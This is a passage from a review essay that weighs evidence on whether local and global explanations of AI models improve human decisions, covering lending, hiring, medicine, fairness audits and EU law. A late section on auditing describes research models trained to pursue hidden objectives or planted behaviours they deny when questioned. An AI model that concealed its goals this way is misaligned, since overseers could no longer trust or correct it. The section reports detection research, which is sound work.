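A bigger problem is that the groups labelled model-centric in the original experiments may not have seen a model-level explanation on its own. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes the loan experiment, whose rule-based explanations were anchors, like those Alufaisan and colleagues used. An anchor covers only the applicant and others who fit its rule, so the loan half of the comparison is between two local explanations.

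For the hiring half, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, list four types of explanation:

- a local explanation of the model
- a global description of the data that trained it
- local and global explanations of the model together
- a hybrid of the data description and explanations of the model.

None of these is a global explanation of the model alone. If the third group represented model-centric explanations, its members could also see local ones. Participants had to ask for the explanations, so some may have decided without looking at them.

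The number of participants is also uncertain. The loan experiment had 192 participants in four explanation groups of similar size, so two of those groups should contain about 96 people, not 146. The reanalysis includes 472 loan decisions with correct predictions, and each participant saw five such predictions, which also suggests about 95 people. The comparison probably includes about 190 participants in total.

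Neither original experiment found the effects that the reanalysis reports. In the loan experiment, no two of the six groups differed significantly in accuracy. The reanalysis left out the group with AI-only support, so its odds ratio of 1.46 cannot show whether contributions are better than no explanation. Need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy among people who saw explanations (*p* = .78). In the hiring experiment, neither the type of explanation nor need for cognition significantly affected accuracy or overreliance.

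The same researchers had already analysed both sets of data, although the paper calls its two hypotheses pre-specified. The new effects appeared only after they selected certain groups and cases. With two tests, a common correction for chance findings would require *p*-values below .025, and these were .030 and .041. The advantage for feature contributions is a reason to run a new experiment, but a weak basis for choosing what to show loan officers.

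The loan participants' written comments suggest why the choice between the two kinds of explanation may matter less than it seems. Ten people who saw contributions wanted to know more about why the AI gave particular features their weights, and twelve who saw rules wanted the reasoning behind them. Both groups had learned something about the model but still wanted a justification for it, much as users of MYCIN and the digitalis program had.

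### Tasks that people know something about

Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) included a comparison with AI predictions shown without explanations. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 percent of people said they knew more about predicting reoffending. Wang and Yin used this difference to test whether the effect of explanations depends on what people already know.

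There were 782 participants in the reoffending task and 561 in the forest task. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five groups:

- no explanation
- global feature importance
- feature contributions for the case
- the most similar past cases
- counterfactuals.

Each participant judged 32 cases, and the model's confidence was high in some and low in others. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. They finished with questions that tested their understanding of the model.

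Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model better, notice when it is uncertain, and have *calibrated trust*, meaning that they follow the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the goal closest to better decisions, because it covers both overreliance and rejecting good advice.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations achieved none of the three goals on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contributions achieved more of the goals than the other types, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. Cau and Spano cite a 2022 follow-up by Wang and Yin in which feature contributions again did well on the reoffending task, whether the model was simple or complex.

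This fits the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues that an explanation computed from the model alone can improve decisions only if people bring knowledge of their own. Someone who sees that a defendant's age raised the predicted risk can ask whether that makes sense, but few people could do the same if the slope of a hillside had affected a prediction. The tasks also differed in their data and models, and the researchers could not assign people's knowledge at random, so knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference.

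The comparison between global importance and feature contributions is also narrow. Both show which features counted, either across the whole model or for one prediction. The experiment therefore tests the effect of that difference in coverage more directly than it tests whether people benefit from knowing how a model computes its answers. A group shown the model's rules or typical errors might have done better or worse than the group shown global importance.

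### Heart disease rules and SHAP lists

Sivaprasad and colleagues used their heart-disease trees to compare local rules, global rules and SHAP. They analysed answers from 49 people, who each saw five patients: one with a SHAP list, two with the single rule that applied to the patient, and two with all the rules for high risk. Within each pair, the tree was simpler for one patient than for the other.

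People ticked the features they thought had influenced the prediction, both before and after reading each explanation. The researchers calculated the share of features that people wrongly ticked or wrongly left blank after reading. They also asked whether people felt they understood how the model would behave for another patient, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Features judged wrongly | Felt understanding |
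|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 12% | 0.66 |
| One rule, simpler tree | 7% | 0.71 |
| One rule, harder tree | 13% | 0.67 |
| All high-risk rules, simpler tree | 19% | 0.72 |
| All high-risk rules, harder tree | 30% | 0.74 |

People made significantly more errors with the global rules than with the single rules, but felt they understood both about equally well. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 38 of the 49 fell into groups that favoured the global rules. People also had trouble with the "even if" wording, and about half or more left out the feature it introduced.

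The error rates exaggerate the disadvantage of global rules, because the correct answer changed with the explanation. People always had to tick the features that influenced the prediction for one patient. With a single rule, the researchers counted the features in that rule as correct. With the global rules, they counted every feature in the tree, including those on branches that did not apply to the patient. Someone who read the global explanation correctly and ticked only the features relevant to this patient would have been marked as making errors.

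The SHAP list and the single rule for the simpler tree described the same model, which makes them the fairest pair to compare. The error rate was 12 percent with the SHAP list and 7 percent with the rule, but the difference was not significant. Everyone saw the SHAP list first, though, so they had less practice when they read it.

The main benefit of a global explanation should be to prepare people for the next patient. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked participants whether they felt prepared but did not test whether they could predict the model's output for a new patient. Participants also made no decisions of their own, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of explanation would improve decisions.

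### When global explanations help

Experiments on global explanations have had mixed results. In some, the explanations helped people understand the model and avoid trusting it too much. In others, they added work without improving performance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to reconcile these results by looking at the tasks used in the studies.

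Ziadeh and Knoche propose that global explanations, which describe the whole model, help when people forecast something from a table of data, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The link between the data and the forecast is unclear in such tasks, so people benefit from knowing how much each feature matters to the model. When the material is text or images, people can judge it for themselves, and a global explanation gives them more to read with little benefit. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument about checking answers. Loan decisions would count as forecasts from a table of data.

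The survey's classification of the studies only partly supports this. Ziadeh and Knoche cite two studies in which global explanations made no difference to performance, and say both involved forecasts based on text. But their table lists one as a judgement about the present based on text, and the other as a forecast based on numbers and categories. By their account, global explanations should have helped in the second study.

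Ziadeh and Knoche also cite Wang and Yin's experiment in one passage as evidence that global feature importance had no effect on people, and in another as evidence that global explanations improved understanding and reduced excessive trust. Both could be true if one passage describes the forest task and the other the reoffending task, but Ziadeh and Knoche do not say so.

They also cite the experiment to support the idea that experts in a field rely more on global explanations, since experts can judge an individual case from the raw data. The experiment doesn't show this, because Wang and Yin tested crowd workers, and feature contributions did best on the task those workers knew more about. The idea is still reasonable, and a senior loan officer may well care more about how a model generally behaves than about how it reached its prediction for one applicant.

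### Showing both kinds together

*Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* tested giving people both kinds of explanation at once, using a system that recommends research papers. After an exploratory study with 30 people, the researchers ran a controlled study with another 30, who saw local explanations of individual recommendations, global explanations of the system, or both.

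*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that people understood better how the system could improve when they had both local and global explanations than when they had only one kind. It found no sign of a difference between local explanations alone and global explanations alone. It also found that the two kinds affect each other. People could adjust the system's recommendations using the terms in an explanation. When they had only local explanations, they liked the terms to vary, because each new term gave them another way to adjust the system. When they could use a global explanation to make adjustments, they could use the local ones just to understand a recommendation, and might expect them to be consistent with the global one.

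The benefit was in understanding, and the sample of 30 was small. Cau and Spano's hiring experiment comes closer to testing decisions, because one group could request local and global explanations together. That group was not significantly more accurate than the groups with other explanations, and it did not rely significantly less on wrong advice.

### A four-group test

A clean experiment would use one model and one set of cases and randomly assign people to four groups. The percentages in this table are invented to show how researchers would read the results.

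| | Without contributions | With contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model-level explanation | Prediction only: 70% correct | Contributions: 72% correct |
| With a model-level explanation | Model-level: 71% correct | Both: 76% correct |

In this example, contributions add two points to the prediction alone and a model-level explanation adds one. If the two worked independently, people with both would score 73 percent. They score 76, and the extra three points are the *interaction*:

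interaction = (both − model-level) − (contributions − prediction only) = (76 − 71) − (72 − 70) = 3

A positive interaction would mean that each explanation makes the other more useful. For example, a loan officer might learn from the model-level explanation that the model treats last year's income as steady, and from the contributions that income drove the prediction for a self-employed applicant. The officer would need both facts to have reason to doubt this prediction. A negative interaction could mean that two explanations are too much to read.

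With a neural network, the model-level explanation would have to be a surrogate, and if the people shown it did badly, the surrogate's errors might be the cause. An additive model avoids this problem because both explanations can match it exactly. Researchers can show its curves as the model-level explanation and calculate each feature's contribution as the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height over all applicants. People could work out the contributions themselves from the curves and the averages, so any benefit from showing the contributions would come from saving people that effort or drawing their attention to the right features.

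Researchers need to test a table of error rates in a separate experiment, because it contains information about real outcomes that the curves and contributions lack. If the model-level group saw both curves and error rates and did better, the researchers would not know whether understanding the calculation had helped.

All four groups should see the same confidence scores, or none, and the same number of the model's mistakes. Adding mistakes makes overreliance easier to measure but misleads people about the model's accuracy. In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano told participants that the AI was right about 83 percent of the time, then chose cases on which it was right only five times in eight. Keeping the true error rate and showing more cases would be better. At 83 percent accuracy, 48 applications would include about eight mistakes. Researchers could then report participants' accuracy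 separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions, including mistakes it made with high confidence.

The experiment would have to be large. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, detecting the three-point interaction with 80 percent probability would take about 420 people in each group. Detecting a one-point gain, like Haag's average effect, would again take nearly 2,000. Few banks could provide that many loan officers, so researchers might start with laypeople and a familiar task, then repeat the experiment with a smaller group of professionals to see whether any large effect also appears among them.

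## When the decision is about the model itself

Before it considers any particular loan application, a bank has to decide whether to use a model, whether the model treats people fairly, and when its officers should follow the predictions. Later, an applicant the bank turns down has to decide whether to contest the result.

Each of these decisions depends partly on facts about the model, so model-level information is more directly relevant to them than to a decision about one applicant. A formula can show that the model uses applicants' age, though not which applicants will default. If the model uses age mainly for people with a short credit history, the feature contributions for an applicant with a long one could make age look unimportant.

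Neither weights nor contributions show how often a model is wrong, so most experiments on when to rely on a model give people its error rates or descriptions of its typical failures.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the model was good and bad at, what medical point of view it took, and what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

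The interviews show what doctors ask for, which may differ from what helps them. The same team then wrote training materials for 20 pathologists, who used the AI assistant in an eight-week study. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that standard performance figures were of little use. The pathologists did not know how accurate they themselves were on each kind of case, so they could not tell when the model was more accurate.

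The team therefore turned the figures into advice. Pathologists sometimes put a cancer in grade group 2 when it belongs in the milder grade group 1, and the model was better at telling the two apart. In the materials, the team told pathologists who were hesitating between the two grades to consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was grade group 1.

Nine of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback afterwards mentioned this advice. With the assistant, those nine graded 78 percent of cases correctly and the other eight graded 72 percent correctly. Without it, the figures were 71 and 69 percent, not a significant difference. The first group therefore gained about seven points with the assistant and the second about three. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the study and do not claim that the advice caused the difference. Pathologists who remember advice for eight weeks may also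 pay closer attention to the assistant in general. Since everyone received the materials, the study cannot show what effect they had.

### Telling people where the model fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a randomised test of this kind of information with 225 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. For each of three tasks, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with warnings about the AI's weak spots.

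Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases from one difficult group and one of five from another. Every case from a difficult group came with a warning that stated the AI's accuracy for that type of case. The AI was right on 73 percent of all cases, although participants read that it was 90 percent accurate.

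| Task | Groups with warnings | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review fake? | Very short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points better than no AI |
| What does a satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant effect |
| Which bird is this? | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points better than no AI |

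Cabrera and colleagues conclude that such descriptions can significantly improve decisions, but both gains in the table are over people who had no AI. Compared with AI-only support, the warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed that harm. People could tell the two species apart once they knew not to trust the AI. On satellite images, people were already right about 90 percent of the time without help, so they had little room to improve.

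The warnings about fake reviews did not improve accuracy on the reviews that carried them. This is odd, because a review is either fake or genuine, so someone told that the AI is right 20 percent of the time can choose the opposite answer and be right 80 percent of the time. A participant who did this for both difficult groups and otherwise followed the AI would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87 percent. Participants who saw the warnings averaged less than the AI's 73 percent. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings did not make it clear enough what to do. A warning such as "This type of answer is usually wrong, so choose the other one" might have worked better.

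The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A bank that judged such warnings only by its officers' ratings could therefore miss an effect like the one found with woodpeckers.

### Teaching failures as lessons

A warning beside each case requires software that recognises the difficult cases. The alternative is to teach people to recognise them. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a method for producing the lessons automatically:

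1. Collect people's own answers, the AI's answers, and a record of when people chose to use the AI.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words, then correct the description using cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Let the learner try a case from the group, tell them whether they and the AI were right, and show them the description and whether to use the AI for such cases.

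For example, one description began as "the highway during the night". After two rounds of correction, it included the missing detail that the highway was uncongested.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. During the task, some people also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI for the current case.

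| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over AI-only support, and the gain was still significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .042). People also answered faster. No other addition to the AI's answers made a significant difference in either task.

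Everyone, including the people without lessons, had read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for several kinds of picture, such as 62 percent for pictures with one to four traffic lights. So the lessons added 5.4 points beyond any benefit from the card, and practice with feedback may have helped people more than reading the rates. A shorter course, based on groups that another method had found, produced 80.4 percent. That is not significantly better than no lessons, but it is also too close to 82.6 percent to show that the content of the lessons made the difference.

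For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues note that people were about 20 points less accurate than the AI. Knowing that the AI is weak in a subject does not help someone who is even weaker in it. People also had some warning already, because the one-sentence explanation with each GPT-3.5 answer sometimes included a statement that the model could not determine the answer.

### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

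Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason behind the null result. They first asked whether GPT-3.5's mistakes fall into groups that are worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of its errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

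The loan model got 200 of 1,000 applicants wrong, and 80 of those errors were among the 200 self-employed applicants. The self-employed have a coverage of 40 percent (80 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (80 wrong predictions to 120 correct ones). For everyone else, the error ratio is 0.18 (120 to 680). A lesson about the self-employed would therefore cover a large share of the errors without making people doubt too many correct predictions.

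Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if the model was wrong at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They found such groups in the exam questions, so a lack of patterns does not explain the failure. The method for finding the patterns is a more likely cause. The generated descriptions were scored from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the known weak subjects. Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25, while simply giving another language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 3.5 and 4.5 in most of the tests.

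The researchers then repeated the exam experiment with the original lessons and 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each question instead of answering the questions themselves. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its mistakes, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

The study had no control group, and people saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The lessons also misled people in some subjects. The share of correct forecasts rose from 13 to 87 percent for general facts but fell from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios, apparently because people matched the questions to descriptions that did not fit.

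Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure is a fairer test of the lessons than the accuracy of final answers, and it does isolate what the lessons teach. But an officer who correctly expects the model to fail still needs a better option than following it. If the officer's own judgement is no better than the model's, the lesson improves the decision only when the officer can ask a senior colleague or gather more information.

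Lessons also go out of date when developers change the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups worth teaching for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found only one, which covered 11.2 percent. If that pattern continues, people will have fewer simple rules for spotting mistakes as models improve, though there will also be fewer mistakes to spot.

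*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions as a team, recommends showing people a running record of the AI's successes and failures in each subject, instead of only a summary beforehand. The record would keep the information current, and people would not have to remember it, which half of the pathologists failed to do. The recommendation still needs to be tested against giving the summary alone.

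### Choosing which model to use

The bank should also consider what officers can learn about a model's mistakes when it chooses which model to buy. The model in the earlier example was right in 82 percent of cases, and 86 percent of decisions were right if officers overrode it in the unusual ones. Suppose a rival model is right in 84 percent of cases and its mistakes follow no pattern. Officers who are right 70 percent of the time cannot improve on the rival by overriding it. The bank would make better decisions with the first model, despite its lower score, provided that officers override it in all the unusual cases and in fewer than one in eight of the ordinary ones. Cabrera and colleagues cite supporting work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people found it easiest to work with AI whose errors were predictable and simple to describe.

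Questions about a model in general can also lead its developers to change it. When the pathologists asked how the assistant handled crushed tissue, the Google team could not answer, because nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. The team later labelled such difficult cases, which helped it describe the model's limits and improve the model. The pathologists also minded missed tumours much more than false alarms, which they expected to catch themselves, so the team adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. No explanation of a single prediction would have prompted these changes, though Cai and colleagues do not measure how much the changes helped.

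### Judging whether a model is fair

Local explanations work better for one kind of judgement about a model. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, had 160 people on Mechanical Turk rate the fairness of a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression trained on records from Broward County, Florida, with race as one of its features.

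The researchers trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on the raw records, and being African American raised its prediction of reoffending. For the second, they adjusted the records to reduce this bias, and the weight on race fell from 0.177 to −0.036. Accuracy stayed at about 67 percent. They also found 23 defendants for whom the first version's prediction would have changed if their race had been entered differently.

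Each participant saw one version of the model and one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of every feature, as a row of plus or minus signs (global)
- for each feature value, such as an age group, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome (global)
- the changes to this defendant's features that would have reversed the prediction (local)
- the outcomes of the most similar defendants in the training data (local).

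Participants rated how fairly the software had made its prediction for each of six defendants, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the defendants came from the group whose predictions depended on race.

On average, people rated the corrected model as fairer than the biased one, and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. The gap between those predictions and the others was wider with the local explanations. It was significantly wider with the list of changes than with the weights (*p* = .02), but the other contrasts between local and global explanations were weaker. This makes sense, because an explanation that a defendant would have got a different prediction "if he had been Caucasian" shows directly that the prediction depended on race. With the weights, people had to work out for themselves that this defendant was close enough to the boundary for race to change the prediction.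 Dodge and colleagues do not name any one kind of explanation as the best at revealing bias in the model as a whole.

Participants who saw the explanations still disagreed about what counts as unfair. About a third considered it fair to use race or were neutral, and this group did not rate the biased model as less fair. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw global explanations. The researchers found these patterns by adding people's attitudes to the analysis and then dropping terms that were not significant, so the patterns need confirmation.

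The experiment made the unfair predictions easy to find. The prediction depended on race in a third of the cases each participant saw, but in only 23 of the 1,015 cases in the test data. Somebody checking the model with 30 randomly chosen local explanations would have about an even chance of seeing no such case. The formula shows the weight on race directly, so an auditor could use it to find out that the model uses race, and use local explanations to find out which defendants this affects. However, participants in this experiment only gave a rating and did not have to decide whether a court should use the model.

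### Auditing a model for planted faults

A large neural network has no weight on race that auditors can look up, but they can test its behaviour and look at the internal features that become active as it runs. To measure whether looking at these features helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it.

Guo and colleagues applied their decision-theoretic measures to a small audit of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic comments. The auditor saw a text, one model's continuation of it, and one to five of the most important internal features, each with a short description. The auditor then had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The auditor was itself a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the results do not come from people.

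| Internal features shown | Change in accuracy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 points | −1 to 1 |
| Two | 0 points | −1 to 7 |
| Three | 2 points | 1 to 3 |
| Four | 3 points | 2 to 4 |
| Five | 4 points | 3 to 5 |

The interval for two features is so much more lopsided than the others that it may contain a misprint. The simulated auditor benefited more as it saw more features, but it used them poorly. An ideal agent would get nearly all of the available information from the first three features and almost nothing from the fourth and fifth.

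A gain of four percentage points on one text could still matter, because an auditor can examine many texts from the same model. Suppose an auditor judges 55 percent of texts correctly without internal features and 59 percent with them. If the mistakes are independent, the majority verdict over 101 texts would be right about 84 percent of the time without the features and 97 percent with them. Real mistakes would be less independent, since an auditor who misreads one text will tend to misread similar ones. A loan officer cannot pool evidence this way, because each applicant has a separate outcome.

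*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which inspired this task, used human auditors. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams combined internal features with searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, so their success does not show how much the internal features helped.

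*AuditBench* (2026) compares the tools more directly. It consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation, that the models do not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that relied only on questioning it. Some tools that gave good results on their own did not help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that tools for reading internal activity did not help an AI predict another model's behaviour. Both studies used AI investigators, and experienced human auditors might make better use of the same tools.

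### Contesting a result

An applicant who contests a refusal needs to find something wrong with it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale divide the explanations such an applicant might receive into two types.

A *model-centric explanation* covers the system as a whole. It can include the model's purpose, its training data, its accuracy on new cases, a simplified account of its logic, and its developers' tests for bias. A *subject-centric explanation* starts from one person's case. It can show an applicant what changes to her data would have led to a different result, which people in the training data resemble her, or whether the model makes more mistakes than usual about people like her.

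These types do not correspond exactly to model-level explanations and feature contributions. Both types can include error rates, for example, which give information about real outcomes. The types differ in whether the explanation starts from the system or from the person.

Edwards and Veale consider subject-centric explanations more useful for seeking a remedy, though hard to produce when the data are complex. The type of explanation an applicant needs depends on her complaint. If the bank recorded a missed payment that she actually made, a list of feature contributions can lead her to the mistake. She needs the model's error rates if it is unreliable for self-employed people, because the contributions to her own result will not reveal that problem.

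Edwards and Veale doubt that explanations are the best remedy. Someone harmed by a bad decision usually wants it changed, and few people have the time or expertise to examine an algorithm. The two scholars suggest that outside auditors, who can test a system's inputs and outputs across many people, may protect those affected better.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in the non-binding preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had that right.

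The EU's Court of Justice largely answered them on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her finances as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. It ruled out sending her only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

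The ruling therefore favours a subject-centric explanation, and a full model-level explanation can fail to meet the standard even when it is accurate. This fits the evidence on comprehension, since people shown the whole model answered only half of Xuan and colleagues' questions about it correctly.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover a loan that an officer reviews. The Court had already narrowed that gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

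Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with AI advice. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

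The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so applicants may not be able to use it from the original date.

Lawmakers can have good reasons to grant a legal right to an explanation even if it never makes a decision more accurate. People may deserve to know why a bank refused them, and they cannot easily challenge a decision without knowing its basis. The existence of the right is therefore not evidence that explanations improve decisions. Researchers could test whether it also corrects mistakes. A bank could randomly vary the explanations it sends with refusals, then have independent reviewers judge every refusal, contested or not. A useful explanation would lead more of the wrongly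 refused applicants to contest the result, without prompting just as many extra appeals from those rightly refused.
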